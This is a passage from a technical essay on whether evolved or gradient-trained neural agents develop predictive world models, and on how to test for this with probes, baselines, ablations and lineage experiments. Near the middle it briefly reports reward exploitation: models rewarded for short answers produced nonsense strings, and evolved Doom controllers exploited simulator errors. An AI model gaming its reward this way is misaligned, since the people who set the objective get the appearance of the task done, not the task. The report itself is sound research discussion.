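**Neutral changes.** The evidence that evolution accumulates changes with no effect on the score is much stronger, and the best of it comes from language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares two ways of training the same model with four billion weights: an evolution strategy and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. The two methods reached similar accuracy. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy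 rose from 20.5 per cent to 75.1 per cent with evolution and 74.5 per cent with GRPO. But evolution moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did.

It is easy to see why. Suppose a weight has no effect on the score. Each candidate gets some noise on that weight, and the update multiplies this noise by the candidate's score, which is high or low for unrelated reasons. With only 30 candidates, the products don't cancel exactly, so the weight takes a small random step every time. If all $d$ weights behaved like this, the expected squared distance after $T$ updates would be

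$$\frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\alpha$ the step size. For Hoy and colleagues' settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $N = 30$ and $d$ about four billion), this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks and 400 updates, the formula gives 173 and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was drift, and the small part that improved the answers hardly shows in the total.

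An idealised gradient method leaves weights that do not affect the reward where they started. Incidental features in a gradient-trained network would therefore come from the initial weights or arise as side effects of useful changes. Evolution can also produce them through drift.

Drift can also degrade abilities that selection doesn't maintain. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that a model's score on Countdown nearly stopped improving after about 200 updates of an evolution strategy. Its score on an older, unrelated test kept falling, to roughly 10 per cent below its best, while GRPO left that score stable. An evolved agent's forward model might decay in the same way if it no longer affected the agent's fitness. The effect depends on the settings, however. With 10,000 candidates instead of 30, the formula gives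 a distance about 18 times smaller.

Evolution doesn't need derivatives, so it can train networks with parts that switch abruptly. The binary version of Risi and Stanley's driver is one example. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a larger one, a recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers and whose only nonlinearity comes from numbers hitting the limits of their range. With a population of about a million, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventional network trained by gradient descent. The two networks had different architectures, so the gap doesn't show which optimiser is better. The language model's fitness was its prediction accuracy, so prediction was rewarded directly. Neither example gives a reason to think that discrete parts make an unrewarded predictor more likely.

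An evolution strategy climbs the mean score of its cloud of candidates, so it can end up on a broad hill rather than a higher but narrower peak. Suppose one network scores 100 but its mutants average 60, while another scores 90 and its mutants average 85. An evolution strategy would move towards the second, and gradient ascent on the score itself would move towards the first. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) makes this distinction. Its main result, as summarised by Qiu and colleagues, is that in networks of nearly 167,000 weights, an evolution strategy's solutions withstood random changes to their weights better than those from a method that followed the gradient at a single point.

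It is unknown how this would affect prediction. A forward model that depends on many weights working together might be fragile, so evolution would tend not to produce it. Or selection might favour a redundant version that survives damage. The experiments measured how scores changed under mutation, not what the robust networks represented.

### The same picture from two different networks

The most striking comparison of internal structure uses networks that draw pictures rather than control agents. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined small networks that each draw one image. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting each hidden neuron's activity across the same pixels shows how the network builds the picture.

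Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons and connections. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in a regular layered form, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The copy's picture looks identical to the original.

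The bred network and its gradient-trained copy differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the gradient-trained copy, the hidden layers are a patchwork with no overall symmetry until the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

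Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a "fractured entangled representation". It is *fractured* because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye, in separate pieces that don't share anything. It is *entangled* because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such networks, including large language models, even when the outputs are excellent. A driving agent might likewise anticipate left-hand bends with one set of neurons and right-hand bends with another, and drive well without any general model of how the road moves when the car turns.

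Picbreeder relied on visitors to choose which images to keep, so its skull does not show that evolution in general builds tidier models than gradient descent. Visitors kept whatever they found interesting and were not trying to breed a skull. People tend to like symmetry, so the lineage became symmetrical and then face-like long before it looked like a skull, and each step could build on the regularities already there. The gradient-trained copy had the finished skull as its target from the start. A genetic algorithm with a task score, like the one that produced the racing driver, is in the same position as the copy, because it keeps whatever scores best, whether or not it is symmetrical.

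Kumar and colleagues make this point themselves, citing an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same fracturing. The lack of a fixed goal may therefore have mattered more than the use of evolution. NEAT also starts with small networks and grows them, which probably helped as well.

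Another reason for caution is that Kumar and colleagues analyse only three images in depth, which people had picked from a vast number of possible images by a process that suits this kind of network. A fairer test would also include images that gradient descent found first. Each network also represents only a still picture, so the networks can differ in how they represent it but not in whether they predict what comes next.

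### Language models

The largest networks trained with evolution strategies are language models, and researchers have often compared them with models that learned the same task by reinforcement learning. Their results conflict on which method works better. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3 per cent on Countdown with an evolution strategy and 14.8 per cent with the better of two versions of GRPO. For the same model and task, Abdi and colleagues report 53.0 per cent with an evolution strategy and 56.4 per cent with GRPO. These large differences suggest that implementation details matter more here than the choice between evolution and gradients.

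Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether the answers were right. When trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for straying from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. It never did so when trained using the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the evolution strategy selecting for the average reward across a cloud of nearby parameter settings. This can't always stop models from exploiting flaws in their training, since Ha and Schmidhuber's evolved Doom controllers exploited errors in their simulated world very effectively.

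Published comparisons of the models' internal structure seem to cover only the weights. Hoy and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the weights hardly changed under GRPO, compared with 2 to 4 per cent under evolution, and that the two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. Yet accuracy did not drop seriously anywhere on the straight line between the two trained models' weights. This fits their account of drift, in which the two models share the important changes and differ mainly in inconsequential ones. Finding out whether the models represent the task in the same way would require probing or editing their internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

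Even if they did, we would learn little about whether prediction emerges without being rewarded. These language models had already learned to predict the next piece of text before evolution or reinforcement learning changed their weights, so any predictive structure found afterwards could have come from that earlier training. The population sizes suggest how much the earlier training contributes, since 30 candidates were enough to improve an already trained model, while building one from scratch took vastly more. A useful comparison would start both methods from random weights on a task such as blind navigation, where the reward has no term for prediction and researchers can test what each agent has learned by copying one agent's memory into another.

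## How to test whether a predictive feature is incidental

Copying one agent's memory into another can show that the memory holds something useful, but not how it got there. Suppose we find that an evolved driver's hidden state $h$ carries information about the next bend. Four further claims are easy to run together:

- *Presence*: someone could read this information out of $h$, and could not get it just as well from the current picture.
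- *Origin*: evolution put it there, so the random networks of the first generation had less of it.
- *Use*: the driver would steer differently without it.
- *Selection*: it spread or persisted because of its effect on the steering.

A random memory can supply a car's speed to a controller, so a feature can be present and used even though evolution did not produce it. A mutation that improves cornering might also sharpen a forecast that the controller never reads, in which case evolution produced a feature that is not used. A feature can also spread for one reason and later become useful for another. Removing it from the current champion would then lower the score, even though its current usefulness did not cause it to spread.

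Biologists have argued about selection in this sense for decades. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, criticised the habit of dividing an organism into traits and proposing an adaptive story for each one. Their title refers to the tapering triangular surfaces between the rounded arches that support the domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Putting a dome on arches always creates these triangles, though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted them for the mosaics. (Strictly speaking they are pendentives, as *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* explains.) Biologists now use "spandrel" for any feature that arises as a by-product of something else. An evolved network's architecture can produce spandrels too, because almost any recurrent network keeps traces of its recent input.

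### Whether the information is there

The usual test for whether a predictive feature is present is to train a probe to predict $o_{t+k}$, the observation $k$ steps ahead, from $h_t$, and to score it on unseen drives. A high score alone is weak evidence, because consecutive images are usually so similar that even a forecast of no change can score well.

Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, measured how much of a score can come from this resemblance, using video models trained to predict. Each model was given a few seconds of first-person household video and had to pick the true continuation from eleven clips of the same video, 27,000 times in all. Guessing would be right 9.1 per cent of the time. Maheshwari then switched off the predictor, so that the model picked the clip most similar to the video it had been given.

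| Model | Predictor on | Predictor off |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 73.6% | 44.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, larger version | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller version | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| DINO-WM | 13.6% | 31.5% |

Both versions of V-JEPA 2 score more than four times as well as guessing, but their predictors add only 3 or 4 percentage points. The larger version's figure is less reliable because its control used the smaller version's image encoder. On one-second clips, the smaller version scored 50.0 per cent with its predictor off and 45.2 per cent with it on. DINO-WM beats chance, but its predictor makes it worse. That model takes a robot's actions as input and household video has none, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs in its usual setting.

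An evolved driver has no separate predictor to switch off, but an experimenter can still score a forecast of no change on the same drives. Where things move steadily, a forecast of steady motion is harder to beat. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded trained agents' positions from their recurrent networks, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, more accurately than a baseline that used the average distance moved per step. The paper treats this as a sign of memory and planning. An agent that tends to walk in straight lines would give a similar result if its network stored only its position and heading, so it would help to compare the probe with a forecast that the agent continues its current motion.

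The next baseline is a probe that receives only the current observation. If it does as well as the probe on $h$, the memory adds no predictive information beyond the observation. The baseline after that is a probe on an untrained network of the same shape, which shows how much predictive information the architecture provides before any evolution.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows why testing a predictive feature takes more than one baseline. In one task, an agent sees an object near the start and must remember it to choose the right way at a distant junction. The paper tests whether probes can decode the object from the network's memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the current observation scored 0.53, so the answer was not in view. Probes trained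 on shuffled labels scored about 0.5, which ruled out a flaw in the procedure. But probes of an untrained network's memory scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Without this last baseline, the memory could easily have been attributed to training, although random weights were enough to produce it.

The agents' success also had little to do with how well a probe could decode the object. An extra reward for exploring raised the success rates of two common kinds of recurrent network from chance to about 92 and 98 per cent, while the probes' scores rose by less than 0.09. Malegaonkar and colleagues had predicted that decoding would improve, but concluded that they could not evaluate the prediction because the probes' scores were near their ceiling from the start.

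For evolved agents, the untrained baseline is easy to get wrong. Badly scaled random weights make the baseline look poor, which exaggerates the effect of evolution. The random networks should have about the same range of activity as the evolved one, and the baseline should include many of them because some will do better than others by luck.

Probing an agent's ancestors can show whether the information builds up over generations, provided that every ancestor and random network is given the same recorded images and actions. Bush and colleagues probed the Sokoban player at checkpoints during training, using a separate dataset for each checkpoint. If an evolutionary study did the same with each ancestor's own drives, the data would change along with the network. A skilled driver takes smoother lines than a beginner, so its future is easier to predict from almost anything.

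### Why a good probe score does not mean a forecast

We can state what the probe is looking for as a quantity of information:

$$I(h_t;\,o_{t+k}\mid o_t,a_t,\ldots,a_{t+k-1}) = H(o_{t+k}\mid o_t,a_t,\ldots,a_{t+k-1}) - H(o_{t+k}\mid h_t,o_t,a_t,\ldots,a_{t+k-1}).$$

The first term on the right is our uncertainty about the future observation if we have the current one and the actions in between. The second is what remains when we can also read $h_t$. (The measure $R$, used on the block-catching agents, has the same form but concerns the present.)

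In the earlier example, the ball is at position 13. If it is equally likely to be moving left or right at 3 places per frame, its next position is 10 or 16, so the picture leaves one bit of uncertainty. If $h$ stores the previous position, we can work out the direction and therefore the next position, so the formula gives one bit of information. It also gives one bit if $h$ stores the next position, because either position determines the other once we know the ball is at 13. We therefore cannot use the formula to tell which one $h$ stores.

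The network computes $h_t$ from past observations and actions, so $h_t$ cannot contain more information about the future than a complete record of them does. Malegaonkar and colleagues define a memory state as perfect if, given that state and the current observation and action, the rest of the history would not improve a forecast of the next observation and reward. A complete record of the past meets this definition, even though it is not a forecast.

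Another practical problem with the formula is that if the driver chooses the actions, the later ones reveal information about the later observations. For example, if it brakes three frames after time $t$, we can infer that a bend came into view. It is safer for the experimenter to choose the actions after time $t$, at random or from a script.

To find a forecast, we look for a calculation that the probe could not have done itself. Suppose a ball moves right at 3 units per step toward a wall at 15. From 8 it reaches 11, but from 13 it bounces off the wall and ends up at 14. A linear probe that receives position and velocity cannot predict both the free flight and the bounces. If a linear probe on $h$ can, the network must have done much of the calculation. Steering offers a similar test, because the same turn of the wheel shifts the road further when the car is going fast. If a linear probe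 on $h$ recovers the right shift at every speed before the next picture arrives, the network has combined the action with the speed rather than just storing both.

Random networks can partly pass this test too. They transform and combine their inputs in many ways, some of which happen to help predict bounces, so we still have to subtract their performance from the evolved network's. Richens and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. When researchers fit a probe to known answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the combination of the two.

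### Whether the driving depends on it

To test for use, we can take the information away and see what happens to the score. Let $w$ be the direction in $h$ that the probe reads, scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the average value of $w\cdot h$ over a drive. Replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h-m)\,w$$

fixes this one quantity at its average and leaves everything else alone. Setting it to zero would be simpler, but zero might be a value that the controller never normally receives, and the car could then crash for that reason alone.

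Any damage to a network may lower its score, so we need to compare the edit with a random change that removes the same amount of activity. If $w\cdot h$ usually varies by 2 and the activity along a random direction by only 0.5, removing the first disturbs the network four times as much, and the comparison is unfair. In Sokoban, some random changes sent the agent along the long route about a third of the time, so this control can change the conclusion.

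A feature that looks important may not be. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) studied a network in which some units became active one after another, like the "time cells" that neuroscientists have found in animals. Removing any one of its 50 units did not significantly reduce its performance, and the two units whose removal reduced accuracy the most were not in the sequence. But several units may share a function and compensate for each other's loss, so it is better to remove groups of units as well as single ones.

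Even when editing a feature hurts performance, the reason may have nothing to do with the future. The direction that predicts the road's position ten frames from now probably also carries information about where the road is now. One way to address this is to edit only the part of $w$ that probes for the present state do not use. That may leave very little to edit, which would itself be informative.

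**Correct and incorrect predictions.** Another approach is to keep everything about a prediction except its being right. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, the September 2026 audit of language-model agents, applied this idea to training with its mismatched targets and random rewards. These were the results on household tasks in a text world, when the agents chose from a list of possible actions:

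| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks done at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on mismatched targets made the agents worse at predicting than before training, but they kept 89 per cent of the improvement on the tasks. With the coin flip, agents kept 73 per cent. When the agents had to compose their own actions without a list, those with mismatched targets did better than those with true ones (14.5 per cent against 9.0). In a second text world, agents with mismatched targets kept less than half of the gain, but that comparison is less useful because every group finished fewer than 2 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt.

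The audit shows that accuracy and success can rise together when most of the success comes from something else. Likewise, if fitness and decodability both rise over a thousand generations in an evolving population, it doesn't follow that either one raised the other. But the audit does not show that these agents had no use for prediction, which the language model they started from could already do fairly well.

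An experimenter can also change what the agent sees, for example by blacking out the camera just before a bend, and compare the driver with a copy whose memory is reset at the same moment. If both leave the road at the same place, the memory was not guiding the car. If only the original gets round, it must have used its memory, but what it stored could be as simple as "keep turning for twelve more frames". The blindfolded robot that counted its way round corners would pass this test. Failure is even harder to interpret, because a driver that has never seen a black screen may react erratically whatever its memory contains.

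Changing the dynamics has a similar weakness. If we double the strength of the steering, a driver that forecasts with the old steering will turn too far, but so will one whose reflexes evolved to fit it. We would learn more from a change that affects only a forecaster. For example, we could evolve drivers on tracks where every sharp left is followed by a sharp right just outside the camera's view, then test them on tracks without the sharp right. A driver that expects the right-hand bend should start to move across for it anyway, while one that only reacts should drive as before.

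The most elegant test would recover a model from the agent's behaviour alone, using the either-or goals of the recovery theorem. As Richens and colleagues point out, their procedure does not have to be fitted to known answers, so the model cannot have come from the probe. But the procedure needs an agent that accepts many goals, and the racing driver has only one. It may also miss a model in an agent that predicts well but plans badly.

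### The risk of circular reasoning

Richens and colleagues also object to tests that edit an agent's internal activity. In these tests, researchers change what they take to be the agent's model of the world and check whether its behaviour changes as it should if the world itself had changed. According to the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that always adapts well to such changes in the world must already have a causal model. Assuming that the agent will adapt therefore means assuming what the test was supposed to establish, and Richens and colleagues warn that the argument "risks circular reasoning".

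This seems right about the argument but too pessimistic about the experiments. Editing the Sokoban player's plan might not have changed its behaviour, so the experiment did test whether behaviour depends on the edited activity.

Circular reasoning is more likely to come from the researchers' choices. If they try fifty edits and report only the three that made the agent behave sensibly, or decide that a direction encodes a forecast because the agent responded as if it did, they have partly guaranteed their own success. They can avoid this by writing down the expected result before making the edit. Suppose the probe's estimate is that the road will be 10 pixels to the left, and the experimenter changes this to 20. The expected result is how much the car usually steers when the estimate is 20, which can be measured from recordings of ordinary driving. A match would show that the agent uses an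 estimate of where the road will be, but not that it has a general model of the world.

### Whether selection favoured it

All of these tests examine the finished agent, but whether a feature was selected for depends on the agent's evolutionary history. Artificial evolution has a large advantage over biology here because the experimenter can keep every ancestor.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program received extra time for performing any of nine logical operations on its inputs. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the places where they agree. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, while the easiest operations only doubled it.

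The ancestor could copy itself but perform none of the nine operations. In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent through 344 steps at which a program differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. To find out which instructions EQU depended on, they replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first program that could perform it, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. EQU disappeared in 35 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations, so evolution had built EQU largely from parts that were already useful.

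The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed one of the simple operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared. The next mutation had depended on a change that was very harmful on its own, so it isn't enough to ask whether each mutation raised fitness when it appeared.

Lenski and colleagues came closest to testing selection for a particular effect when they calculated how each final step to EQU would have affected fitness if EQU had earned nothing. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, usually through a single mutation. Without the reward, 20 of the 23 final steps would have been harmful because they damaged other abilities, so they were favourable only because of EQU. The other three would have been favourable anyway, so we can't tell from their success whether selection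 acted on EQU.

(Knockouts have the same blind spot here as in neural networks. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program that the researchers could write. It had spare parts, and removing one instruction at a time did not reveal them.)

A racing driver's line of descent is just as easy to recover. Without crossover, each network has one parent, so we can rebuild every ancestor from the starting weights and the random seed of each mutation. Lenski and colleagues did their knockouts in the first programs with EQU. We could go further and remove the predictive feature from each ancestor in turn. If the feature appears in generation 300 but removing it doesn't lower the score until generation 700, it spread as a by-product and became useful later. If removing it lowers the score as soon as it appears, selection could have favored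 it from the start.

Noisy scores make this test difficult. The best evolved driver's score varied by 72 points from track to track. To detect a loss of 5 points with reasonable confidence, we would need about 1,700 separate tracks for each version of the network, or fewer if both versions drive the same tracks. The same noise affected selection, which usually relied on one drive per candidate, so a feature worth 5 points might be useful without having been selected very effectively.

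One test is to evolve new populations in which prediction has no value and see whether the feature still appears. The difficulty is to change nothing else. In car racing, the simulator could copy the game, run the copy ten frames ahead with the steering held still, and give the resulting latent code to the controller but not to the memory. Most forecasting by the memory would then be pointless. In the comparison populations, the controller would get a second copy of the current code in the same slots, to keep the networks the same size. If memories in both groups carried equally good information about the future, selection for prediction could not be the reason.

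A difference between the groups would need careful interpretation too. Lenski and colleagues also evolved 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None acquired it, even though its reward was unchanged, because the simpler operations that had served as stepping stones were no longer rewarded. Similarly, giving the controller some information about the future might remove the benefit of a simpler feature, such as a good estimate of speed, that a forecast would have built on.

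A third test is to let prediction evolve, then remove its benefit and continue evolution. Biologists call this relaxed selection. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews what happens to traits in nature when an important reason for having them disappears, and finds no simple rule. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom but still recognise snakes as predators. Arctic ground squirrels have lost both after about three million years without snakes.

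Lahti and colleagues attribute such differences to a trait's other effects. A trait disappears faster if maintaining it uses resources. It may last if it shares genes with something useful, although they note that nobody had demonstrated this directly in a natural population. A feature's survival therefore doesn't prove that selection never favoured it.

The bacteria that lost their anticipation of maltose were a good test case because needless preparation slows growth, so selection acts against it. A useless forecast usually doesn't lower a neural network's fitness, because the fitness function doesn't penalize activity, so only drift would remove it. If the relevant weights are about 0.1 in size and each mutation adds noise of 0.01, a hundred mutations add noise as large as the weights ($0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$). If each generation's mutation hits one of three modules, that takes around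 300 generations. A fair comparison needs sister populations that evolve for the same time while prediction still improves fitness. If the feature fades where prediction no longer helps but lasts in the sister populations, selection was probably maintaining it, although this result wouldn't show why it first spread.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evolved driver averages 900 points and we want to know whether its memory predicts the road. Every result in this example is invented.

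We record 200 drives. At random moments, a script takes over the controls for ten frames, so the actions do not reveal what the driver saw. We train linear probes on 150 of the drives to predict the road's horizontal position in the image at the end of those ten frames, and test them on the other 50. We then run the same recordings through 20 random memories with the same shape and a similar range of activity.

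| What the forecast uses | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Nothing will change | 0.41 |
| Current latent code and the scripted actions | 0.63 |
| The same, plus hidden states from a different drive | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the evolved memory's hidden state | 0.84 |
| The same, plus a random memory's hidden state (average of 20) | 0.82 |

The last row shows that evolution contributed little, if anything, to the memory's predictive power. The evolved memory explains 0.21 more of the variation than the picture and actions do, and the third row shows that this gain does not come from giving the probe more numbers. But a random memory adds 0.19, so evolution accounts for at most 0.02 of the gain. Even that is doubtful, because the random memories range from 0.78 to 0.86 and six of them score higher than the evolved one.

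Next we remove the directions that the probe uses, and the driver's average score falls by 120 points. Removing random directions with the same amount of activity lowers it by 30 points. So the driving depends on this information, although evolution did not put it in the memory. As a check, we freeze a random memory and evolve the rest of the agent around it, and this agent scores 895.

In every generation of ancestors, the memory holds about as much information about the future as a random one. Removing it does almost no harm at first, but does more as the driver improves. This suggests that the controller evolved to use information the architecture already supplied. Continuing evolution without the benefit would not help much here, since drift would only turn one more or less random memory into another. We would have to look at the controller's weights, which might well combine a stored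 position and speed into a forecast.

Suppose instead that the evolved memory had scored 0.93, above all 20 random ones. We would evolve ten populations with the benefit of prediction and ten without. If the first group averaged 0.92 and the second 0.83, and if the ancestors in which the extra information first appeared lost points when it was removed, there would be a strong case that selection had favoured that information. Before calling the memory a forecast, we would still have to check that it correctly represents the effect of steering at different speeds.

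Few experimenters will have the computing time for every test, so it matters which explanation each one can exclude.

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a forecast of no change | A score that comes only from a slowly changing scene | Whether the memory contributes |
| Beat a probe on the current observation | Information that is already in the picture | Whether the memory stores the past or a forecast |
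| Beat untrained networks of the same shape | A by-product of the architecture | Whether the agent uses the information |
| Linear probe gets bounces, or steering at different speeds, right beyond the random baseline | A plain record of past inputs | Whether the agent uses the result |
| Removal costs more than equally large random changes | Information that the agent ignores | Whether it matters as a forecast, and why it evolved |
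| Agent copes with a blackout better than a copy with its memory reset | Pure reaction to the current picture | A count, a rhythm or a habit of continuing |
| Agent makes the expected error when a regularity changes | Reflexes that ignore what usually comes next | Whether it has a forward model or a single learned link |
| Recover a model from choices between goals | A model that exists only in the probe | Whether the agent uses it to plan |
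| Removal costs points in the ancestors where the feature first appeared | A feature that became useful only later | Other effects of the same mutations |
| Feature appears only in populations where prediction pays | A feature that evolves regardless | Whether the other populations lost a stepping stone |
| Feature fades faster once prediction stops paying | A feature that selection was not maintaining | Side effects of new adaptations, and why it first spread |
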